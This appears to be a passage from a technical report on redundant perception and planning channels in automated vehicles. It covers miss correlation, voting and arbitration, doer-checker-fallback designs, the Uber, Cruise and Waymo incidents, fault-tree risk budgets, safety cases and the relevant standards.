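3. Establish what was really there from a source that does not depend on either channel, such as surveyed targets on a track or sensors beside the road. If the channels' own outputs serve as the reference, nobody will notice a pedestrian whom both missed.
4. Count the encounters that both channels missed, those that only one missed and those that neither missed.
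5. Calculate the miss rates p₁ and p₂ and the joint miss rate p₁₂. The estimated correlation is

   ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

6. Calculate separate results for night, fog, rain and other conditions, and weight the miss rates, including the joint one, by how common each condition is in the ODD.
7. Repeat the measurement whenever either channel is retrained.

Suppose that in one million encounters each channel misses 100 pedestrians, 10 of whom both channels miss. The estimate of ρ is then 0.10. Its precision depends much more on the number of misses than on the number of encounters. With 10 shared misses out of 100, the 95% interval for ρ is about 0.05 to 0.18, so the second channel could reduce misses by a factor of between 6 and 20.

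A standard textbook formula gives the standard error of a correlation as 1/√(N − 3), where N is the number of observations. Here it would give an interval of only 0.098 to 0.102. Gottschalk and colleagues could use this formula because they assumed a true correlation of zero, but it gives much too narrow an interval for rare failures that overlap. Even the wider interval assumes that encounters are independent. If many of the misses come from one foggy evening, the tester should recalculate ρ many times on random selections of whole drives to see how much it varies.

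If the channels share no misses, the failure-free rule applies to the misses of one channel. If the camera has 100 misses and the lidar repeats none of them, ρ is below about 0.03 at 95% confidence. Showing that ρ is below 0.01 takes 300 such misses, or 3 million encounters if the camera misses one in 10,000.

Searching fleet recordings for pedestrians whom the camera missed can save time, but it biases the results if testers use lidar detections to find them. The lidar will then have a perfect record in the sample, and the correlation between camera and lidar misses will appear to be zero or lower whatever its true value. Testers can avoid this by staging difficult scenes on a track, where they know the position of every target, and weighting each type of scene by how often it occurs on the road.

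## Deciding between channels and stopping safely

When a camera channel reports a pedestrian and a lidar channel reports an empty road, the car must act within a fraction of a second, without confirmation of which is right. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives this problem as one reason why duplicating the main driving function does not by itself make it safe. Engineers call the part that settles such conflicts an arbiter. If no channel is fit to continue the trip, the arbiter must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that usually means a stop.

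### What a vote can settle

Voting works well for a single number. If three channels put the car ahead at 41, 42 and 90 metres, the median is 42, and one wrong channel cannot push the median outside the range of the other two. Object lists are harder because the software must first work out which entries refer to the same object. A pedestrian at 20.1 metres in the camera's list and one at 20.9 metres in the lidar's list may be one person or two. Once the software has matched the entries, the channels can vote on whether the object exists and combine their estimates of its position.

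Averaging the channels' outputs can be unsafe when those outputs are trajectories. Suppose a crate one metre wide lies in the middle of a wide, empty road. One channel plans to pass 1.5 metres to the left of its centre, and another plans to pass 1.5 metres to the right. Both plans are safe, but their average runs straight into the crate. A third channel might plan to stop, so all three plans could differ and still be correct. Switching between the left and right plans every 0.1 seconds is as bad as averaging them, because the car keeps heading for the crate. An arbiter therefore has to choose one whole plan and keep to it.

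Inexact voting treats two outputs as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which three channels each perform the whole driving task and two similar outputs form a majority. If no two outputs are similar, the voters send nothing and the car carries out a stop stored in advance.

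The tolerance is hard to choose. With a tolerance of 0.5 metres and paths offset by 0, 0.4 and 0.8 metres, the second path agrees with both of the others, but the first and third disagree. A tight tolerance makes the car stop even when every channel is right, and a loose one can treat a safe path and a dangerous path as the same. If two channels stop producing output, the voters accept the third channel's output even if it is wrong, because no other channel is left to outvote it.

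### Braking on one signal or on two

Emergency braking is a yes-or-no decision, so the designer can choose how many channels must request it. Suppose each channel makes one false request per 1,000 hours and misses 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians it should brake for. If the car brakes when either of two channels requests it, it makes nearly one false stop per 500 hours. Requiring both channels to agree almost eliminates false stops, but the car then fails to brake if either channel misses a pedestrian.

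The table assumes that errors are independent and that each false alarm lasts one second:

| Rule | False stops | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two | 1 per 500 hours | 1 in 1 million |
| Both of two | 1 per 1.8 billion hours | 1 in 500 |
| Two of three | 1 per 600 million hours | 1 in 330,000 |

The longest intervals between false stops are unrealistic, because a cloud of steam can trigger false alarms in several channels at once. If 1% of each channel's false alarms coincide with one from the other, requiring both channels to agree before stopping gives one false stop per 100,000 hours. Misses overlap too, and a correlation of 0.1 between the two channels' misses raises the joint miss rate from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000.

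Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* describes braking on any sensor's request as the "worst case approach". For a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, one false stop per 500 hours means 20 a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false stop does. Suppose a real emergency arises once per 1,000 hours. Compared with requiring both channels to agree, braking on either one prevents about one collision and adds about 1,000 false stops every 500,000 hours. Braking on either is therefore safer if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those added stops cause an equally serious crash. That seems likely at 20 mph in a city, but much less likely on a motorway with a truck close behind.

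A two-out-of-three vote avoids most of this trade-off but requires a third channel. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the paper's simplified design, separate camera, radar and lidar channels each track objects, check the safe distance and request emergency braking if the car is too close. The car brakes when two channels request it, so one faulty channel can neither cause a stop nor prevent one.

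Their worked example shows how much testing such a design might save. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. A Bayesian estimate with a flat prior adds one to each count and two to the total, which gives miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The vote fails if at least two sensors miss the same person:

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

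A tester who treated the whole system as a black box would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate. This hundredfold reduction depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. If the failures of each pair of sensors had a correlation of 0.1, the vote would fail at least 25 times as often.

### The dependability cage

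Instead of choosing between two perception channels, a monitor can treat their disagreement as a warning. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, call their version a dependability cage. The general concept has a situation monitor, which checks whether the car is in circumstances that its developers considered, and a function monitor, which checks its behaviour. They built the function monitor for a camera channel and a lidar channel:

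1. Compute a region of interest around the car from its speed, steering angle and dimensions.
2. Remove objects outside this region from both channels' lists.
3. Remove outdated detections, and record an inconsistency if one never found a match in the other list.
4. Compare the class, distance, width and height of the remaining objects, and match those whose differences lie below set thresholds.
5. Report the lists as consistent if every object has a match or both lists are empty.

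Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor in a laboratory with a stationary 1:8 scale model car. In the first scene, a wooden figure of a pedestrian stood outside the region of interest. Only the lidar channel detected it, and the monitor correctly ignored the disagreement. In the second, the figure stood inside the region and the monitor reported an inconsistency. In the third, both channels detected a traffic light and the monitor reported agreement.

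All three results were as expected, but they only demonstrate the logic and don't measure the error rate in real traffic. The two channels were also less diverse than their names suggest, because both used the same small object detector, YOLO Nano, and the distances to objects came from the lidar camera. If both channels miss a pedestrian, both lists are empty and the monitor reports agreement. Aslam and colleagues left how the car should respond to an inconsistency to future work, so a complete system would still need an arbiter.

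### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye uses majority voting for braking but argues that a majority is well defined only for yes-or-no decisions. Three systems that estimate the shape of the lane ahead, for example, may produce three slightly different curves. Mobileye's alternative gives the three systems different roles. The primary and the fallback each estimate the lane, and the guardian checks whether the primary's estimate is valid. If it isn't, the car uses the fallback's estimate instead.

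For braking, this gives the same result as a two-out-of-three vote. Suppose the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which necessarily matches one of the other two.

A wrong output requires at least two errors. Either the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, or the guardian rejects the primary and the fallback is wrong. In the second case, either the primary was wrong or the guardian should have accepted it. If each system errs independently with probability ε, the probability of a wrong output is

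ε² + 2ε²(1 − ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³.

For an ε of 1 in 1,000, this is about 3 in a million. A Mobileye investor presentation also gives a bound of order ε² for majority voting, again assuming that the errors are independent.

Like any checker, the guardian may have an easier task than the primary. But a guardian that checked only whether the estimated lane stays on the road surface would accept a lane that leads into oncoming traffic. Engineers therefore have to measure the guardian's errors as carefully as the primary's.

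Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* describes two separate development fleets, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar. This is a demanding test of whether each subsystem can drive on its own. However, the two fleets never encounter the same scene at the same moment, so their separate records cannot show how often both would fail together.

### Selecting among checked trajectories

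An arbiter can also select a whole trajectory from those that a checker has accepted. In the crate example, it could select the left or right path, and either would be safe.

The most common arrangement uses separate channels for the doer, the checker and a fallback that stops the car. The checker compares the doer's trajectory with its own picture of the surroundings, so the doer's perception errors do not carry over to it. An envelope can be used to prove that a safe fallback manoeuvre exists, but a separate channel keeps that manoeuvre available if the doer's computer fails. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that doer-and-checker designs depend on an ideal monitor.

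A car with a second full planner may not have to stop. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several arrangements in tests where the preferred channel proposed a dangerous trajectory. Every arrangement with a second opinion detected the danger, but they differed in what happened next:

- A basic monitor with a stopping fallback ended the trip.
- A design that merged the channels' estimates of free space could continue after a perception error, but had to stop when the main planner itself was at fault.
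- Rules in the style of RSS could restrict the car's motion, but could not plan a way around an object that the main channel had overlooked.
- The Safety Shell, which selects among complete channels, kept driving. Adding a slower, safer third channel did not reduce its speed in the tests.

The advantage comes from having another complete planner ready, which requires another complete development effort. It also depends on the checks, because a selector that evaluates two trajectories incorrectly may replace a safe one with a dangerous one.

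### The comparison by The Autonomous working group

The Autonomous is a network of companies and researchers that the automotive software company TTTech Auto started in 2019. Its safety and architecture working group compared published designs and reported its results in late 2023. According to the summary in Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*, the group used six criteria: availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and the safety of the intended functionality. It classified the designs as monolithic (a single channel), symmetric (several equal channels) or asymmetric (channels with different roles).

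The designs the group considered most suitable all combined a doer, a checker and a fallback. This combination keeps the car controllable after a failure and lets engineers divide the safety requirements among the channels. The group considered it a key challenge to make the channels sufficiently independent.

Drago and colleagues put numbers on four designs from the group's set, for a Level 4 car on a highway. They assumed that each complex component fails once per 100,000 hours and that 30% of failed components produce wrong outputs instead of going silent. They also assumed that a stored emergency stop succeeds 85% of the time. In one design, AD-EYE, a supervisor sets limits for the main channel, but nothing checks the fallback's output. The model gave these rankings:

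| Arrangement | Safety after 35,000 hours | Time until the car stops or fails | Chance that the trip eventually ends safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doer and fallback, each with its own checker | Highest | Long | Lower |
| Doer and fallback with one checker for both | Second | Short | Second highest |
| Three voting channels that rarely disagree | Third | Longest | Lower |
| AD-EYE | Fourth | Medium | Highest |
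| Three voting channels that often disagree | Lowest | Shortest | Medium |

Designs that keep driving after a first failure are useful for passengers, but they give a second failure more time to occur. This explains why the design with two checkers leads after 35,000 hours but does worse over an unlimited period.

The poor result for channels that often disagree comes from the stored stop. In that version, correct channels fail to reach a majority once per 10,000 hours. Because the stop has a 15% chance of failing, this alone causes one dangerous outcome per 67,000 hours, even when no component has broken.

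A long time before failure can also be misleading. AD-EYE ran longer when failed components were more likely to produce wrong outputs. Drago and colleagues suggest this is partly because a faulty fallback can go unnoticed, so the car keeps driving without a working one.

These rankings come from a model that nobody has validated against real vehicles, and two of the five researchers work at TTTech Auto. The model gives components constant failure rates, so it leaves out cases where fog or a hidden pedestrian causes several channels to fail even though their components are working. The model is more useful for understanding why designs differ than for choosing one.

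### What channels must not share

Two channels can look separate in a diagram and still depend on the same cable. The designer has to trace every input and output of both channels and look for common parts:

| Shared part | What one fault can do | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A short circuit shuts down both channels | Two supplies with isolation between them |
| Computer | A crash or overload stops both | Separate computers with different software |
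| Clock | A wrong time makes both misplace moving objects | Separate time sources that monitor each other |
| Sensors | Dirt or damage blinds both | Separate sensors of different types and in different places |
| Map | A missing road closure misleads both | One channel that can drive safely without the map |
| Brake actuation | Both channels request braking and nothing happens | A second brake system with its own controller |

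Complete separation is expensive, so real designs compromise. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) analyses a BMW design with two channels that can each perform the driving task. The fallback channel has its own sensors and control computer, and both channels have brakes and steering, but only the main channel includes the drive unit. A car that has lost the main channel entirely can presumably still steer and brake but not accelerate, so it could stop but might be unable to leave a tunnel.

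The channels also share the arbiter. Drago and colleagues assume two identical copies of it in each design, which protects against a broken unit but not against a programming error in both. The arbiter therefore has to be simple enough for engineers to verify completely. Törngren and colleagues add that interactions between channels must not create new kinds of failure, which could happen if each channel reacted to the other's evasive manoeuvre.

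### From a failure to a safe stop

When a failure occurs, a fail-safe system goes straight to a safe state, while a fail-operational system keeps working. vbw's *Safety for Automated Driving* (2019), a presentation from a Bavarian business association, also describes fail-degraded operation, in which the car provides a safe but reduced function for a limited time until it reaches a minimal risk condition.

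A Level 4 car usually needs at least this reduced function, because braking on the spot can be dangerous. Törngren and colleagues give the left lane of a highway and a tunnel as examples. Their supervisor channel must therefore be able to choose between manoeuvres, such as an emergency stop or a move to the side of the road. They also require the car to seek a minimal risk condition if the supervisor fails, because a later failure of the main channel would leave nothing in control.

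The stored stop in Drago and colleagues' designs is the last resort, so it has to work when both copies of the arbiter have failed. The car must therefore keep it downstream of the arbiter, for example in the brake and steering controllers. A car at 30 m/s (67 mph) that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that went straight on would end up about 11 metres from its original path, so the stored plan must include steering. Even with steering, the car is driving nearly blind and cannot respond to a vehicle that moves into its lane during those 10 seconds. At 10 m/s in a city, the same stop takes 3.3 seconds and 17 metres, so a stored plan is much more likely to remain valid.

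### Uber in Tempe: two systems and one brake

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's final report, the automated driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. The system had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

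The ADS detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. To prevent false emergency braking, Uber had programmed a one-second delay in which the system checked the danger and the safety driver could intervene. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded a warning and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

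The car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when it recognised the emergency, so it covered much of the remaining distance during the delay. By a simple calculation, it would have hit her at about 24 mph if it had started braking at 7 m/s² after 0.2 seconds. Uber's method of reducing false stops also delayed necessary ones, and the company had made the safety driver the fallback. The driver was looking at a phone for much of the trip, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

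The car also had a second channel that could have braked, the automatic emergency braking fitted by its manufacturer, Volvo. Uber's design disabled it whenever the ADS was in control. One reason was that the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Another was that the brake controller had no rule for which command to follow if both systems requested braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself, but they suggest that the safeguard most likely to have saved her was disabled partly for lack of an arbiter.

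### Cruise in San Francisco: a fallback that moved the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet.

In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise traced this to its collision detection software, which had wrongly identified a side impact. The programmed response was to move out of traffic instead of staying still. Pulling over is often a better minimal risk condition than stopping in a lane, because it reduces the risk from following traffic. It was disastrous here because the car relied on a wrong classification and did not establish that the space underneath it was clear.

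Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ruling out such a rate through driving alone would take 30 million to 300 million miles under the failure-free rule. A simulation that placed a person under the car after each type of collision, and then injected a wrong classification, could have exposed the hazard much sooner. Cruise changed the software in its 950 vehicles to keep them stationary after such a collision.

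### Waymo's power outage: many cars with one fallback

A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Some Waymo vehicles stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that answers came late.

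Waiting for confirmation is a cautious response for one car, but a fleet shares its remote workers, and the outage was a common cause of requests to them. In an invented example, 900 cars each reach a dark signal every three minutes and 10% of those encounters lead to a request, which makes 30 requests per minute. If each takes 30 seconds to answer, ten workers can handle only 20 per minute, so the queue grows by ten cars per minute. A fallback can therefore work in every test with a single car and still fail when hundreds need it.

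Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This reduces the number of requests but also removes some human checks, so the company has to show that the cars' own decisions at these signals are good enough.

### Checks for a minimal risk condition

A stationary car is not necessarily safe, as these cases demonstrate. Before relying on a minimal risk condition, a developer can check the following points and test each by injecting the failure:

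1. **Contact with people.** After any collision, or any contact that the car cannot explain, it should stay still until reliable evidence shows that nobody is under or against it. Testers should include people whom no sensor can see.
2. **The stopping place.** The planner should rank the places it can reach, and avoid railway crossings, tunnels, fire station exits and the middle of intersections. Testers should also block the preferred place at the last moment.
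3. **The remaining equipment.** Power, sensors, steering and brakes must last longer than the manoeuvre. If the nearest safe place is 600 metres away and the car drives at 25 m/s, they must work for at least 24 seconds plus the time needed to brake.
4. **Conflicting commands.** Testers should send simultaneous commands from the ADS, the manufacturer's emergency braking and the fallback, and confirm that the brakes follow the intended priority.
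5. **Absent or overloaded help.** The car needs a safe default if a remote worker does not answer. The developer should test the service with most of the fleet requesting help at once.
6. **Leaving the condition.** Engineers should define who or what may release the car, and a fault that disappears for a moment should not be enough. Emergency workers also need a way to move the car if it is blocking them.

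## Calculating the combined risk and making the safety case

A developer may know that a checker misses 0.1% of dangerous proposals and that a fallback fails in 1% of interventions, but still not know how often the car will hurt someone. A fault tree combines such figures by starting with the harmful event and working back through the failures that can lead to it. If two failures must both happen, the developer multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of the second given that the first has happened. If either failure is enough, the developer adds their probabilities, provided that they are small.

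### A fault tree for an invented car

Suppose a learned planner makes one dangerous proposal per 1,000 hours, or 1,000 per million hours. Perception errors cause 200 of these, for instance because a pedestrian is missing from the object list. The other 800 are errors of planning. Three routes lead from a dangerous proposal to a dangerous outcome:

1. The planner's perception errs, and the checker accepts the proposal because its own perception errs too.
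2. The planner errs for another reason, and the checker misses it.
3. The checker rejects the proposal, but the fallback fails.

The rate of dangerous outcomes is

R = λ[qs + (1 − q)m + φ(1 − qs − (1 − q)m)].

- λ is the rate of dangerous proposals, here 1,000 per million hours.
- q is the share of them that come from perception errors, here 20%.
- s is the share of those perception errors that the checker's perception repeats.
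- m is the share of the other dangerous proposals that the checker misses, here 0.1%.
- φ is the share of interventions in which the fallback fails, here 1% at first.

The table gives dangerous outcomes per million hours for three designs:

| | Checker uses the planner's perception | Checker has its own perception | Design that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared perception errors (s) | 100% | 5% | 0.05% |
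| Fallback failures (φ) | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Outcomes from shared perception errors | 200 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Outcomes from other missed proposals | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Outcomes from fallback failures | 8.0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **209** | **20.7** | **1.0** |

If the checker uses the planner's object list, the total is about 2.1 in 10,000 per hour. A tester could truthfully report that this checker stops 99.9% of the dangerous proposals it can recognise, even though it accepts one in five of all dangerous proposals. If the checker instead has its own perception, which repeats 5% of the planner's perception errors, the total falls to about 2.1 in 100,000 per hour.

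That is still 21 times the road-testing target of one dangerous outcome per million hours. Improving only one part does not close the gap, because either a perfect second perception system or a perfect fallback would still leave 10.8 per million hours. In the last column of the table, reducing shared errors to 0.05% and fallback failures to 0.01% meets the target.

The figure of 0.05% is very demanding. When errors are rare, s is almost the same as the correlation between the two channels' misses. In Nagao and Machida's simulation, the least correlated pair of camera detectors had a correlation of about 0.20, 400 times higher than 0.05%. The misses of a camera and a radar should be less correlated than those of two camera detectors, but nobody has shown that the correlation is this much lower.

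### What the tree leaves out

The design in the last column meets the target with no margin. The tree assumes that the checker rejects every proposal caused by a perception error if its own perception is correct. If it accepted 0.1% of those proposals, the total would rise to 1.2 per million hours and the car would miss the target.

Each probability must also be an average over the conditions in which the car needs that safeguard. Suppose the fallback fails in 0.01% of interventions on dry roads and 1% on wet roads, and a tenth of interventions are on wet roads. The average is 0.109%, so fallback failures alone cause 1.1 dangerous outcomes per million hours. Measuring φ only on a dry track would give an estimate of 0.1 per million hours.

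False interventions need their own branch. If the car makes one unnecessary emergency stop per 100 hours and 1 in 10,000 of these stops leads to a dangerous outcome, these stops alone use up the entire target. Broken parts, harmful stopping places and wrong answers from remote workers also need branches.

### Can learning theory supply the numbers?

Engineers routinely estimate failure probabilities for hardware, but seldom for software. ISO 26262 includes no explicit estimate of them and relies on rigorous development to keep the risk from software acceptable, as Kaindl and Kramer point out. They want to hold learned components to a stricter standard by carrying a bound on each component's error rate into the hazard rate of the whole system. A typical bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

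Error_true ≤ Error_measured + f(H, D, δ).

Here H is the set of models that training could have produced, and D is the training data. If the bound is too high, the developer adds training data and repeats the process.

Kaindl and Kramer acknowledged in 2020 that the bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors. Tight bounds would work well in a fault tree, but bounds this loose are more useful for choosing between networks than for calculating risk. Adding hand-picked edge cases to the training data can also break the assumption that training and later use follow the same distribution. Even a tight bound for each of two perception networks would not supply s, because s depends on whether they err in the same scenes.

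### The cost of testing each branch

The alternative is to bound s by counting cases. By the failure-free rule, showing with 95% confidence that s is at most 0.05% requires 3.0/0.0005, or about 6,000, cases in which the planner's perception erred and the checker's did not. Such cases occur on the road 200 times per million hours, so collecting them takes 30 million hours, whereas testing the whole car directly against the target takes 3.0 million hours.

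| Figure to prove | Cases needed without a failure | How often they arise on the road | Hours on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared perception errors, 0.05% | 6,000 perception errors | 200 per million hours | 30 million |
| Other missed proposals, 0.1% | 3,000 other dangerous proposals | 800 per million hours | 3.8 million |
| Fallback failures, 0.01% | 30,000 interventions | 1,000 per million hours | 30 million |
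| Whole car, 1 per million hours | None in particular | – | 3.0 million |

This result does not depend on the chosen numbers, because the time needed to test the perception branch is 3.0/(λqs), where λqs is the rate of dangerous outcomes allotted to this branch in the tree. A branch allotted a tenth of the total risk therefore takes ten times as long to test as the complete car. Proving the branches one by one on the road can never be quicker than testing the complete car there.

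Producing the cases deliberately saves time. At ten minutes each on a test track, 6,000 cases take 1,000 hours. Fallback interventions are the easiest to produce because a tester can trigger one at any moment. For the checker's rules, testers can produce cases by injecting proposals.

A developer can also divide the permitted risk differently. Allowing 0.1% for shared perception errors, 0.05% for other misses and 0.04% for fallback failures also gives a total of 1.0 per million hours, but requires 16,500 cases instead of 39,000. This division halves the number of perception errors needed for testing, but the checker must miss half as many of the other dangers. With either division, three separate results at 95% confidence do not give 95% confidence in all of them together. Replacing 3.0 in the rule with 4.1 ensures 95% confidence in all three, but raises 6,000 cases to about 8,200.

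### Producing perception errors off the road

To measure s, the tester needs scenes in which the planner's perception failed, with the fog, glare or half-hidden person that caused the error, because the same cause may make the checker's perception fail too. Deleting a pedestrian from the planner's object list does not produce a valid case, because it shows what the checker does when its own perception is right but not how often that perception is right.

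The staged scenes must also include every important type of error. Suppose 5% of the planner's perception errors on real roads happen in clouds of steam, which nobody staged, and the checker's perception also fails in half of those cases. Then s is at least 2.5%, or 50 times the required value. This branch alone would cause 5 dangerous outcomes per million hours, even though all 6,000 staged cases passed.

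A sample of errors from the road can put an upper bound on this risk. If none of 120 recorded errors belongs to a type missing from the tests, the missing types make up less than 2.5% of all errors at 95% confidence. Collecting 120 dangerous perception errors takes about 600,000 hours. If the developer can also show from the physics of the sensors that the checker's perception fails in at most 1% of any missing type, those types add no more than 0.025% to s, which is half of the allowance. 12,000 staged cases without a failure would cover the other half. Without the argument from physics, the developer would need 6,000 recorded errors, which would again take 30 million hours.

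Harmless errors are more common. If the planner's perception makes 100 harmless errors for every one that leads to a dangerous proposal, a fleet could record 6,000 errors in about 300,000 hours. Using them assumes that the checker's perception performs as well on dangerous errors as on harmless ones. It may well do worse on the dangerous ones, because a person the car notices too late was often partly hidden from every sensor.

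Splitting the risk therefore reduces the testing needed only if the developer can produce valid test cases without waiting for dangerous situations to occur on the road. This seems achievable for fallback braking. Producing valid cases for perception is the weakest step in the calculation, and a simulator helps only as far as its sensor data are realistic.

### From the tree to a safety case

The fault tree provides the argument of a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement publishes a standard for such cases, and its *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) ties the claim of safety to a particular application. The claim for the invented car should therefore name the software release and the ODD. For example, the claim might be that release 7 causes at most one dangerous outcome per million hours on the streets and in the weather that its ODD covers.

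The argument is that the three routes in the tree are the only important ones and that their rates add up to no more than the target. Each figure then becomes a smaller claim:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Field record that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner makes at most 1,000 dangerous proposals per million hours, 200 of them from perception errors | At most 80 in 100,000 hours of supervised driving, including at most 12 from perception errors | The test roads and weather match the ODD | 16 dangerous proposals in 10,000 hours |
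| The checker's perception repeats at most 0.05% of the planner's perception errors | Staged scenes and a sample of errors from the road | The staged errors resemble the real ones | 2 shared errors in a million hours |
| The checker misses at most 0.1% of other dangerous proposals | 3,000 injected proposals without a miss | The injected proposals cover the dangers in the ODD | 3 misses in a million hours |
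| The fallback fails in at most 0.01% of interventions | 30,000 triggered interventions without a failure | Grip, brakes and timing are as tested | 2 failures in a million hours |
| No other route adds noticeable risk | Hazard analysis and incident records | The analysts knew of every important hazard | A dangerous outcome that fits none of the three routes |

The last column makes it possible for evidence to overturn the safety case. If the claim about shared perception errors is true, they happen at most 0.1 times per million hours. The chance of two or more in a million hours is then at most 0.5%, so two such errors are good grounds for withdrawing the claim. The chance of a single error is at most about 10%, so one error justifies an investigation. The limit of 16 dangerous proposals works in the same way, but even if the claim is true, the number of proposals will exceed the limit in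 about one check out of 20. A developer who checks every week should therefore expect a few false alarms a year.

Some of these records are hard to collect. If both perception channels miss a pedestrian, neither produces an entry that a computer could count, so the developer has to look for indirect signs. One example is a person who first appears on an object list closer than the stopping distance, even though nothing had been hiding them.

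Waiting for two shared errors in a million hours is also slow, since a hundred cars driving day and night would take more than a year to accumulate those hours. Developers therefore add leading indicators, which count the precursors of harm. At a UN working group in October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of simple indicators on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832. An area of 0.883 means that distance ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. This accuracy may be enough to reveal that a new release follows other cars too closely, but crashes are so rare that most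 alarms would be false.

### What the standards require

Five documents matter most for such a case. Their status in November 2026 is as follows:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition, 17 March 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, verification and validation of a whole ADS | Published in 2025 |
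| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval of vehicles with an ADS | Draft, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The same technical rules, for countries outside the UN approval system | Adopted in June 2026, with no legal force until a country implements it |

UL 4600 is the most direct guide to the safety case. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard uses a claim-based approach and prescribes the topics a case must cover. The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* lists several topics from the first edition, including the qualification of software tools, safety performance indicators, maintenance and independent assessment. The first edition set no pass/fail criteria and no benchmarks for road testing. A developer can therefore follow the standard and still choose a poor target, so the choice of target needs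 a separate argument.

ANSI/UL 4600 does not prescribe a format for the safety case. Its criteria are for judging a case, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The scope text in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and calls for design teams to add hazards specific to their own vehicle and ODD. The third edition appeared about six months before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. UL reported that this edition added autonomous trucks, a more precise definition of one kind of safety performance indicator and requirements for behaviour after an incident.

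ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It counts a model as AI if human knowledge does not completely define how the model reaches its results. By this definition, the invented car's perception and planner are AI, but a checker made only of fixed rules is not. If the checker has its own learned perception, the specification covers that part too.

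Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to complete the system's safety analysis and requirements before starting work on the AI component. The specification then gives guidance on the development process and on monitoring AI performance throughout the vehicle's life, but it doesn't provide a method for deriving a network's requirements from those of the whole car. The fault tree partly fills this gap by turning a limit of one dangerous outcome per million hours into a limit of 0.05% on shared perception errors. A perception team that reports only average detection accuracy has not shown that it meets this limit.

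ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole vehicle at Levels 3 and 4, from design through verification and validation to operation. It replaced ISO/TR 4804, which grew out of *Safety First for Automated Driving*. A developer would normally use ISO/TS 5083 for the system-level work that ISO/PAS 8800 starts from.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Of the rules in the table, only the UN ones can determine whether a company may sell a car. They cover systems from Level 3 upward and come in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Under a 1958 agreement, whose members include Japan, South Korea and the EU, an authority tests and approves a vehicle type and the other members recognise the approval. Under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, the text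 is a template that each country may adopt.

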